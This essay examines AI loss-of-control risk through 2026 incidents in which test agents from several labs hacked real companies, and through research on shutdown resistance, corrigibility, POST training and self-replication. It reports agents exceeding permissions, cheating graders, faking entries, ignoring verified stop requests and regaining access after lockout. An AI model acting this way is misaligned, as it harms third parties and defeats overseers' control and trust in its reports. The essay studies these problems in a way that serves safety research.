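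The attack on Hugging Face ended without OpenAI knowingly stopping it. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The METR investigators don't know why, though they suspect that some outside process killed them. Hugging Face then locked out the rest. Other agents kept attacking OpenAI's own research systems for another week. On 19 July, responders began halting the test runs about five and a half hours after the alert. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the work it knew of on that family of models and locked away the weights, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. An operator that holds all the weights can evidently take more than a week to find everything it needs to shut down.

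During its defence, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the record of the attack with leading commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards unexpectedly blocked its requests. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the analysis meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. The attackers did not face such safeguards because OpenAI had turned them off. Hugging Face has an interest in this account because it earns its money from open models, but the account fits the argument by Narayanan and Kapoor that open weights help defenders. Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack, but does not conclude that commercial models should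 drop their safeguards.

### The Anthropic and Meta disclosures

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents in six of those runs, the earliest in April. Anthropic's instructions had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing company. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company's database and continued even after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code that ran on 15 real systems, after reasoning its way back to the belief that it was in a simulation. An unreleased model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Neither of the two victims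 Anthropic had reached had noticed anything. Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). That describes the open internet connection well but is generous about Opus 4.7's behaviour.

Meta's case became public on 5 August. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, in *The Information*, reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company and changed its internal systems. Meta blamed a mistake by Irregular, which was its testing partner too. Irregular called it the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed and denied that there had been any "sandbox escape", according to *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing*, a Reuters report carried by Shepparton News. Two days after the disclosure, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester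 (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to question Meta's containment, its ability to spot unusual behaviour as it happens, and how it approves tests with reduced safeguards. A Meta spokesperson quoted in Willison's (2026) *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* compared the break-in to those at other companies. The break-in resembles Anthropic's cases much more than OpenAI's, in which the agents had to defeat a barrier.

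Google knew in July about three similar cases involving its model, but disclosed them only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked (Willison, 2026). Google said the model had done no harm and had stopped each time once it found that the target was a real company.

### A loss of control or a lapse in security

The case for treating the OpenAI incident as an ordinary security failure is fairly strong. The company gave impossible tasks to an unusually persistent model, turned off the usual protections and then misjudged its own alarms. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to break into systems during these tests can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. On this reading, the remedies are ordinary: better barriers, fewer broken tests and staff who act on alerts.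 The Anthropic and Meta cases fit this reading even better, because someone had left the test environments open.

But the problem is less temporary than this explanation suggests. Developers turn safeguards off in tests to learn what their models can do, so they will keep running their newest and least understood models with the least protection. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, so its product safeguards would never have covered it. A model can also overstep its permissions without a misconfigured test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

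OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and accepts that today's models could cause a loss of control. It blames the models' behaviour on cheating for reward, persistence at impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt each other's goals. The models had all four tendencies before they were run on ExploitGym, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of them. The evidence supports the phrase "warning shot", although it is also convenient for OpenAI because it turns one company's failure into a lesson for the whole industry. The agents would have done little harm if the barrier had held, and none if they had reported that their tasks were broken.

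Whether OpenAI lost control depends on the definition. It could no longer reliably direct its agents, which counts as loss of control under the EU's Code of Practice, but it could have shut them down at any time. Under the stricter definition that Bengio and colleagues use, OpenAI did not lose control, because regaining it was not extremely costly. The agents had unauthorised internet access for almost 12 days, from 8 July until responders began stopping the runs on 19 July. They had first gained such access on 26 May, nearly eight weeks before the runs began to be stopped, but repairs in July interrupted it.

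Regaining control cost OpenAI a modest amount of money. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes experts who put the computing cost of the investigation at between $4 million and $15 million. New security measures would add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of OpenAI's training. In late August the company was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. Even if the full cost were ten times the experts' higher figure, $150 million would be a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size.

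Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning fits the case better than most newer definitions. OpenAI had a working off switch throughout but did not know it needed to use it.

### What the cases show about detection, goals and survival

The evidence on detection is discouraging. OpenAI's alarms went off several times before the attack and people misread them, Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest incident, and at least two of its victims never noticed. OpenAI says the monitors it now uses, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is probably true, but the test is easy for a company that already knows what happened. This monitoring also depends on agents writing down what they are doing. These agents were very frank about their cheating, and less frank agents would be harder to catch.

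About 7% of the transcripts that METR's investigators examined contained entries the agents had faked. These were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the grading program. The investigators found little sign of attempts to deceive people, but they acknowledge that their evidence is limited. OpenAI set the dates that the review covered, agreed its seven questions with the investigators, and could remove confidential material. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

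These incidents are not good evidence that the agents had long-term goals. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* (2026) reports that one kept working on its assigned task after it left the test environment. Many collected passwords and access they had no immediate use for, and some put the group's projects ahead of their own tasks. This habit is worrying, but the projects still served the test, and they lasted for days.

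The agents did not cling to their own existence either. Several agreed to experiments that would probably wreck or end their own runs, because the results might help the others. In one group of messages, agents called this "permadeath". This is not very reassuring, because little is lost by ending one run when hundreds of others are running the same model on the same problem.

The incidents provide little evidence of how such agents behave when people try to shut them down. When Hugging Face cancelled their credentials, some agents waited or told the others that the access no longer worked. The outside review stopped at 13 July, six days before OpenAI began its shutdown. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found tools that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to a system that OpenAI had rebuilt two weeks before.

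## Why a system might resist being switched off, and designs meant to prevent it

Long before the 2026 incidents, researchers were asking whether an AI system would resist being switched off. For over a decade, a few of them have tried to design a shutdownable system, one that does useful work and neither resists being switched off nor tries to bring it about. A system that does nothing is easy to switch off, so most of the difficulty comes from requiring the system to be useful.

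### The argument from goals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the argument its modern form. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, described a drive toward self-protection, which he expected in capable systems of many kinds. He later boiled it down to a chess robot. As Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, put it, a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because a robot that is off plays no chess. Nick Bostrom developed the idea in a 2012 paper and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In premises, it runs roughly like this:

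1. A capable AI system has goals and chooses actions that it predicts will achieve them.
2. For most goals, in most situations, the system is more likely to succeed if it stays on.
3. Such a system therefore usually has a reason to avoid shutdown.
4. Unless some other reason outweighs this one, a system that can prevent its own shutdown will do so.

In this argument, a system's reason to stay on comes entirely from its goal, so the argument doesn't require a survival instinct or a fear of death. The reason disappears if something else will achieve the goal instead. This is consistent with the fact that several of OpenAI's agents were willing to sacrifice their own runs.

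The first premise is doubtful for current models. The same language model can pursue opposite aims for different users. The philosopher David Thorstad notes that AI systems may not be well described as maximising goals. But during a long job, an agent behaves much as if it had a goal, and that may be enough to cause trouble.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects mainly to the last step, from the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goals to the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An AI system whose goals included respecting people's wishes might accept shutdown for similar reasons. Omohundro's *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) allows for this, describing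 the drives as tendencies that a system will act on "unless something explicitly contradicts them". The two men therefore disagree mostly about how easily developers can give a system a reason not to act on those drives.

Thorstad is fairly optimistic about that. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. But it is much easier for a system to recognise a monstrous plan when asked about it directly than to give up a useful plan in the middle of a task. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task and then attacked it anyway.

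Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar's mathematical version of the argument assumes that training is equally likely to produce any set of values that fits the training examples. In an unfamiliar situation, each set that favours shutdown is matched by an equally likely set that favours carrying on, and the more ways there are to carry on, the less likely shutdown becomes. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) replies that models do learn general lessons, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake. This is a good objection to the theorem, but models can generalise bad lessons too. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded some of the habits behind the Hugging Face attack.

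### What current models do when someone tells them to stop

In several experiments, models have interfered with a shutdown to finish a task. Researchers disagree about whether this shows self-preservation or only confusion about the instructions. Thorstad cites follow-up work at Google DeepMind in which clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in three leading models. This result is reassuring about those models, but finishing a task is the motive for resisting shutdown that the argument from goals predicts.

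More recent tests are designed to remove the confusion. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of agents at work on programming and other computer tasks, inserted a request to stop, and recorded what a model did next. In the main tests, the model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. Across 63,000 trials of seven models, the models failed to obey 0.8% of requests on one set of tasks, 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions, and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

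The table gives the Terminal-Bench results. The last column shows a separate test in which the researchers hid a stop request in a file or database the agent was reading. The correct response was to ignore the request.

| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no check available | Wrongly stopped by a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
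| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much of the apparent resistance seems to come from doubt about who is asking the model to stop. That doubt is reasonable, because if a model obeys every stop message, any stranger can halt it with a line of text. Gemini obeyed nearly all the genuine requests but also most of the fake ones. Most models disobeyed much less when they were given a way to check whether a request was genuine.

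It didn't eliminate it. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures to stop came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models explained that the task came first or was nearly finished. When told to stop because its budget was almost used up, Kimi wrote that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". These explanations may not be the real causes, but they sound more like an employee who won't leave for a fire drill than a machine fighting for its life. Even so, low rates matter when there are many agents. If 1% of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that exchanged messages in July had ignored a stop request, a dozen would have kept working. (An operator can also cut off an agent from outside, whether or not it agrees, and these tests did not measure that.)

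*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested a wider range of behaviour by giving ten models realistic office tasks with an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules usually forbade. Some shortcuts involved tampering with shutdown controls, while others involved taking another team's resources. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of those cases. Telling a model that the task was critical made little difference, but blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. OpenAI's agents faced a similar situation in July, when many of their tasks were probably impossible to complete honestly.

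### The off-switch game

One way to prevent resistance is to give a machine a reason to keep its off switch working. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game between a human and a robot that aims to do whatever is best for the human but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

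Suppose the robot thinks its action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 probability of being worth −20. Its options have these expected values:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring to a human who always judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is the robot's best choice because the human allows the action only when it is good. The switch is therefore valuable to a robot that aims for a good outcome.

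Real people make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e*, or 6 − 14*e*. This reaches zero when *e* is 3/7, or about 43%. If the human errs more often than that, the robot does better to switch itself off than to defer.

In this example the robot never has a reason to bypass the human, because acting at once has a negative expected value. That changes if the robot is more confident that the action is good.

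| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Robot bypasses the human if *e* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | Never |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 − 12*e* | 33% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | About 9.5% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | 0% |

A robot that is certain its planned action is good gains nothing by deferring to a human. If it values the action at 10, it expects 10 from acting at once and at most 10 from asking first, or less if the human might mistakenly refuse. This is true even if the robot's certainty is unjustified. A robot that was completely sure of a disastrous goal would treat the human's objection only as an error to avoid.

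A system is sometimes right to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that an overly uncertain robot defers to the human so much that it is too inefficient to be useful.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the robot already wants what is best for the human, which is a large part of what developers are trying to achieve. Uncertainty alone doesn't make a system accept correction. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a system whose programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. To accept correction,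 it would have to doubt the instruction itself.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the off-switch game to cases in which neither side sees everything, and finds that an AI system may avoid shutdown even if the human is perfectly rational and both want the same outcome. A system that has information the human lacks can expect the human to press the switch at the wrong time. Future systems may often have such information, or think they do.

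### Corrigibility and utility indifference

Soares and colleagues wanted a system that would accept correction even if its goals were wrong. They call a system corrigible if it tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and makes sure any systems it builds do the same. They studied the simplest case, an agent with a shutdown button.

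The obvious method is to give the agent one score for doing its normal work and another for shutting down once someone presses the button, but the two scores are hard to balance. Suppose the agent expects its work to earn 10 points. If shutting down earns only 3, the agent has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If it earns 30, the agent has a reason to get them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. A score of exactly 10 removes both reasons, but only while the agent still expects 10 points from its work.

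Utility indifference, a technique that Soares and colleagues adapted from work by Stuart Armstrong, gives the agent compensation if someone presses the shutdown button, equal to the utility it would have expected otherwise. The agent then has no reason to use resources to make a press more or less likely, and it still shuts down when the button is pressed. However, before the press, it also behaves exactly as if it believed nobody would ever press the button, which causes two problems.

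The first problem is that the agent won't give up anything to keep the button working. If it wrote software to control heavy machinery on a building site, it would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines obey a shutdown command, just as someone certain there would never be a fire wouldn't pay for a fire escape. If the agent builds other agents, the button may soon control only a small part of the whole system.

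The second problem is that the agent has a reason to arrange its own shutdown after any bad news. Suppose it earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5 points. But it could build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the compensation for a press rises to 10, and the agent expects 10 points however the coin lands. If it couldn't reach the button, it might plan to do something destructive so that people would press it.

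Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about chance might fix the second problem, but they considered the first more basic. They also rejected simply adding penalties for deception, since these would push a clever agent to look for forms of deception its programmers hadn't thought of. Even the meaning of "shut down" is unclear for an agent that is constructing a building, because stopping every machine at once might injure people nearby.

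Goldstein and Robinson take the opposite approach in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024). They propose giving a system the goal of shutting itself down, so that it would switch itself off if it worked out how to escape its operators' control. Soares and colleagues had already warned that such a system would have a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious than it looks.

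### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley showed in *The shutdown problem* (2024) that the difficulty affects a much wider class of agents, by proving three theorems about agents whose choices meet some ordinary-looking conditions. Here, an agent "prefers" one outcome to another roughly if it would reliably choose the first over the second.

The first theorem is that an agent that prefers its button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. The second is that a useful agent will usually have one of these preferences. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts. It might discover from 0 to 5 facts in a short run and from 0 to 5 in a long one, which makes 36 ways to pair a short run with a long run. To be useful, the agent must prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are the same length, so it can be neutral about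 at most 6 of the 36 pairs. It prefers one run to the other in at least 30 pairs, and so will often care whether the button is pressed.

The third theorem shows that an agent patient enough to accept a small loss now for a larger gain later will, in some cases, also accept a loss now to control whether the shutdown button is pressed later. The more patient the agent is, the larger the loss it will accept. This is awkward for developers, because they most want to sell agents that can carry out long projects, which require patience.

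Thorstad objects that the agent in the first theorem hasn't been asked to shut down. Such a request is evidence that something may be going badly wrong, and an agent that cares at all about people's wishes will see some downside to ignoring it. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat the disgusting thing it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. Thornley had considered training agents to dislike tampering with the button, but didn't see how anyone could be confident that the dislike was strong and general enough. The ShutdownMod results partly support both. Most models stopped when they knew the request was genuine, but a few checked the signature and carried on anyway.

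### Agents with no preference between earlier and later shutdown

Thornley's proposed solution is to drop one of the second theorem's conditions, completeness, which requires that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or regards them as exactly equal. People often break this condition. Someone may be unable to choose between a career in music and one in law, and still be unable to choose if the law career paid an extra $100 a year. If they had regarded the two careers as exactly equal, the extra $100 would have made them prefer law.

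*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is an agent's whole run until shutdown. A fact-finding agent trained this way would still prefer five facts to four in runs of the same length, but would have no preference between runs of different lengths. Thornley proves that POST, with some other conditions, leads to a rule he calls Neutrality+. An agent that follows this rule acts roughly as if it were certain that it could not change the chance of shutdown at any moment.

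For example, suppose an agent will run for either one hour or ten. If it leaves its shutdown button alone, the two lengths are equally likely, and it will find 5 facts in the short run or 50 in the long one. If it spends time jamming the button, it will find only 4 or 45, but the chance of the long run rises to 90%. An ordinary agent jams the button because doing so gives a higher average, 40.9 facts instead of 27.5. An agent following Neutrality+ ignores the probabilities and adds the results for the two lengths. It leaves the button alone because that gives a total of 55, compared with 49 for jamming it.

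To train such agents, researchers give them less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, and prevent them from remembering their earlier choices. With the settings in one experiment, an agent that had chosen the long run three times in a row would get a reward of about 0.85 for a fourth perfect long run and 1.17 for a perfect short one. Since it can't remember what it chose before, it gets the most reward on average by choosing the length at random and then doing the job as well as possible.

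In an early test, *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley et al. used very simple agents that collected coins on a grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues, including Thornley, tested larger networks in mazes that the agents hadn't seen in training, each with a button that delayed shutdown. These agents varied the length of their runs as intended, and collected 11% to 18% more of the coins available for the length they had chosen than ordinary agents did. A small language model trained in the same way chose the longer run in 436 of 1,000 written test problems and the shorter one in the rest, whereas an ordinary version always chose the longer one.

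The tests closer to real resistance gave weaker results. In one, a model could earn more by influencing a human overseer in a way that reduced oversight. The ordinary version did so 91% of the time and the specially trained one 47%. A later version of the study, posted on LessWrong as *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, let two models accept a loss to influence when shutdown happened. Training reduced the average probability of this from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. These are large reductions, but an agent that followed Neutrality+ would never accept such a loss.

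Thorstad thinks the method sacrifices too much performance. The coin-collecting score compares an agent only with others whose runs are the same length, so an agent's score doesn't fall when it passes up a longer run in which it could have collected far more coins. A perfectly neutral agent will choose the longer run only half the time, however many coins it offers. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. Thornley argues that agents following Neutrality+ would still be useful in that sense, but Cullen and colleagues left the experiment that would test this for future work.

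The method is also unproven on large models doing real jobs. The two models in the later tests, which a summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* identifies as Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, have about eight billion weights each and are far less capable than the leading systems. Cullen and colleagues had yet to test whether agents trained for POST follow Neutrality+ when outcomes are uncertain, as they nearly always are outside a maze. They hope POST will be easier to train into a model than good values, because a developer can easily see how long an agent ran and reward it accurately. If they are wrong, POST will be a poor safeguard, since the training could fail in the same models whose values had gone wrong. None of these experiments let an agent build other agents, the situation in which utility indifference failed.

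## What a loss-of-control catastrophe would require

If its operator can cut the power, an AI system that ignores a request to stop is only a nuisance. Many other things would have to go wrong for it to cause a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues name three factors: abilities that could undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a setting that gives the system the opportunity. Specifically, the system would have to plan over long periods, have goals that conflict with its operators', reach the outside world, survive discovery, gather resources, and acquire power over physical systems. People would also have to fail to correct it.

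The evidence on these conditions is patchy. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as deception and self-preservation. They asked whether each study measured what it was meant to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. They rated six of the eight properties, and loss of control overall, "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality of the evidence, so it doesn't mean that the risk is small.

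No study scored well on the question about conditions outside the laboratory. For the most dangerous abilities this may never change, because nobody can responsibly release a model onto the internet to see whether it spreads. The grading also covers only systems available up to mid-2025. Uuk and Koivula both work for the Future of Life Institute, so they had no obvious reason to understate the evidence.

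### Planning, goals and access

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could not yet work on their own for as long as a loss of control would require. Agents failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't cope with unexpected obstacles. That judgement now looks outdated, because in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents kept joint projects going for days by leaving each other messages. No single agent had to remember the whole plan, so one agent's limits are a poor guide to what a group can do.

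Still, hacking for a few days is much less demanding than sustaining a campaign for months or years. The July agents worked on technical problems and could quickly see whether a step had succeeded. Gaining lasting power would also take judgement about people, markets and politics, at which agents are much weaker. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists abilities that would have to improve a lot, including long-term planning, hiding actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

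There is plenty of evidence that a system can have goals its developers didn't intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned the wrong goal, and nobody could have known this from its behaviour in training.

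It is harder to show that a system will hide such a goal from people. Uuk and colleagues graded eight properties, and deception has the broadest evidence among them. In one experiment, researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it. But an instruction like that encourages bad behaviour, and the models may have been imitating stories about rogue machines.

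Researchers also disagree about whether models understand their own situation. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, while Uuk and colleagues rate "situational awareness" as weakly implausible. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Uuk and colleagues were also looking for self-knowledge, which is hard to distinguish from memorised facts. A model could recognise an artificial-looking test without knowing much about itself.

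A catastrophe may not require a misaligned system. Stix and colleagues argue that once AI systems have enough access and authority in important places, an ordinary malfunction could set off a loss of control. A person might also release an uncontrolled system on purpose. Bengio and colleagues mention malice, a belief that people should have less control over AI, and a wish to free a chatbot out of emotional attachment as possible motives.

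Access is the easiest condition to meet, since people provide it willingly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a survey of what safety researchers should work on, notes that users can now easily get agents that control a browser or an entire computer, often with access to private files and email. This access makes agents far more useful, so people are unlikely to stop granting it. Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the permissions its task needs, which is sound advice and standard practice in computer security. The July attack showed the limits of this approach, because OpenAI had not given its agents access to the internet or to Hugging Face.

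### Survival after discovery

Once people discover an out-of-control system, they will try to switch it off. It could survive if copies of it were running somewhere its operator couldn't reach. Researchers call the ability to make and maintain such copies autonomous replication. The system would have to obtain its own weights, find a computer powerful enough to run them, start the copy, and keep it running while people looked for it.

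Uuk and colleagues rated autonomous replication only "speculative" because two studies from the period up to mid-2025 had conflicting results. Bengio and colleagues knew of at least one laboratory study in which a model copied what it had been told were its own weights to a new server. They also found that models failed at some routine steps, such as passing the identity checks that cloud companies require before renting out computing power.

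Later evidence is stronger. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes an experiment in which several models broke into a vulnerable server and installed working copies of themselves, which then did the same to further targets. One of the models, Qwen3.6-27B, performed as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Its weights are public, and it runs on consumer hardware.

This shows that models can copy themselves to a poorly protected machine when a researcher sets them the task. It doesn't show that they would do so unprompted, or that the copies would last long if people tried to remove them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to the question of motive, in which an agent has to keep a service running while an automated process repeatedly shuts down parts of it to free up resources. An agent that copies itself under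 these conditions may only be trying to do its job, but it would be just as hard for an operator to remove.

The main obstacle to an escaped system's survival is its size. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, argues that a current large model could not spread secretly, because running it takes so much computing power that somebody would notice. Better hardware and software may change this. A small model can hide in far more places but is usually less capable, so for now there is a tradeoff between capability and concealment. Qwen's result suggests that this tradeoff is becoming less severe.

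Hintze also tested whether a model could reproduce by training a new one. Five of nine leading models wrote a short program that produced a tiny language model, which could produce another in turn but do nothing else. When Hintze tried the approach with a real language model, one of the smallest available, it took days of computing, and the new model learned only part of what the original had learned. Hintze considers this method technically and economically infeasible for large models for now.

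Copying the weights file takes far fewer resources, and the copy is perfect. Hintze points out that perfect copies can't evolve, because evolution needs variation. Unlike bacteria, which evolve resistance to antibiotics, identical copies would not become harder to remove through natural selection. This is mildly reassuring, but a capable agent might not need evolution. It could learn from a failed attempt and leave a note for the other copies, as OpenAI's agents did.

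### Money, machines and physical power

An escaped system would have to steal or pay for computing power. The Singapore Consensus cites two projects, Conway and Moltbook, as evidence that agents can already act with considerable independence, and even earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. It reports credible fears among scientists that some AI systems may soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace".

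An agent that covers its own costs has met only a small part of this condition. To become dangerous, its copies would have to multiply faster than people removed them. If every copy made one more each week, their number would double, and defenders would have to remove more than half of them every week to shrink it. Defenders may be able to do that against a clumsy system on rented servers whose owners want it gone. It would be much harder if the copies were spread across home computers in a hundred countries.

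The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) describes ways a system might turn such a foothold into real power, including hacking, earning or stealing money, hiring or blackmailing people, influencing politics and developing new technology. It emphasises that many of these run into practical limits. Science often needs laboratories and slow experiments, and a factory that makes advanced chips costs billions of dollars. Success also depends on the opposition, which may have powerful AI systems of its own.

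Evidence of AI systems seizing power over the physical world is the thinnest of all. The break-ins of 2026 affected servers, databases and code. Nobody reported agents taking over a power station or factory, although people increasingly control both by computer. Carlsmith notes that automated infrastructure would be easier for an AI system to take over than infrastructure that needs human workers. A system might also get physical work done by paying people who don't know who is employing them. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence on AI persuasion weakly plausible, but it comes from a few narrow experiments, none of which involved anything close to recruiting a workforce.

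### Whether people would correct the problem

Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that it "should make us sit up straight" if early agents broke out of contained environments or obtained resources without permission, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents did both.

Carlsmith calls such events warning shots and gives three reasons why they may not be enough. People may notice a problem without being able to solve it, or may fix only what they can see. If a developer penalises a model for lying, for example, the model may learn to avoid only the lies that people would catch. Warnings may also become rarer as systems improve, because a more capable system can better predict which misbehaviour people will detect. The lack of incidents would then look like progress. Even if everybody accepts that the danger is real, some companies or governments may carry on because they think the risk is lower than others do or that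 the reward is worth it. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to agree about the danger by the 1980s, but emissions continued.

There are also hopeful precedents for restraint. Carlsmith points out that accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer nuclear power stations, and that people have largely refrained from cloning humans. A frightening enough failure of AI might lead to bans that seem politically impossible today.

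The response to the July attack fits both accounts, because OpenAI misread the early alarms but acted once it understood what had happened. People could correct the failure because it was visible and small enough to survive. A failure caused by a system that is better at hiding might not be visible, or small enough to survive.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith combined several of these conditions into an argument and gave a probability for each premise. The argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which make and carry out plans, understand how having power would affect those plans, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, and the last column gives the product of the probabilities so far.

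| By 2070 | Estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
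| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%, without publishing a new figure for each premise.

The third premise contains most of the technical argument. Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but a developer only needs one that behaves well in the situations it meets, with whatever monitoring and restrictions are in place. He was unsure how hard that would be and gave the premise a 40% probability. On the fifth premise, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which would be terrible but far short of ending human self-government.

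The first two premises look more likely to be true now than they did in 2021. Companies are competing fiercely to build capable agents, so there is little doubt about the incentives. Setting both premises at 100% and keeping Carlsmith's other figures gives an overall probability of just under 10%.

Critics of this method object that a long list of premises can make almost anything look unlikely. People hesitate to assign 95% to a claim about the future, so every extra premise lowers the total. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they estimate the next one. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, many of our present assumptions about competent governments and careful companies would have proved wrong, and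 40% for the next step might be too low.

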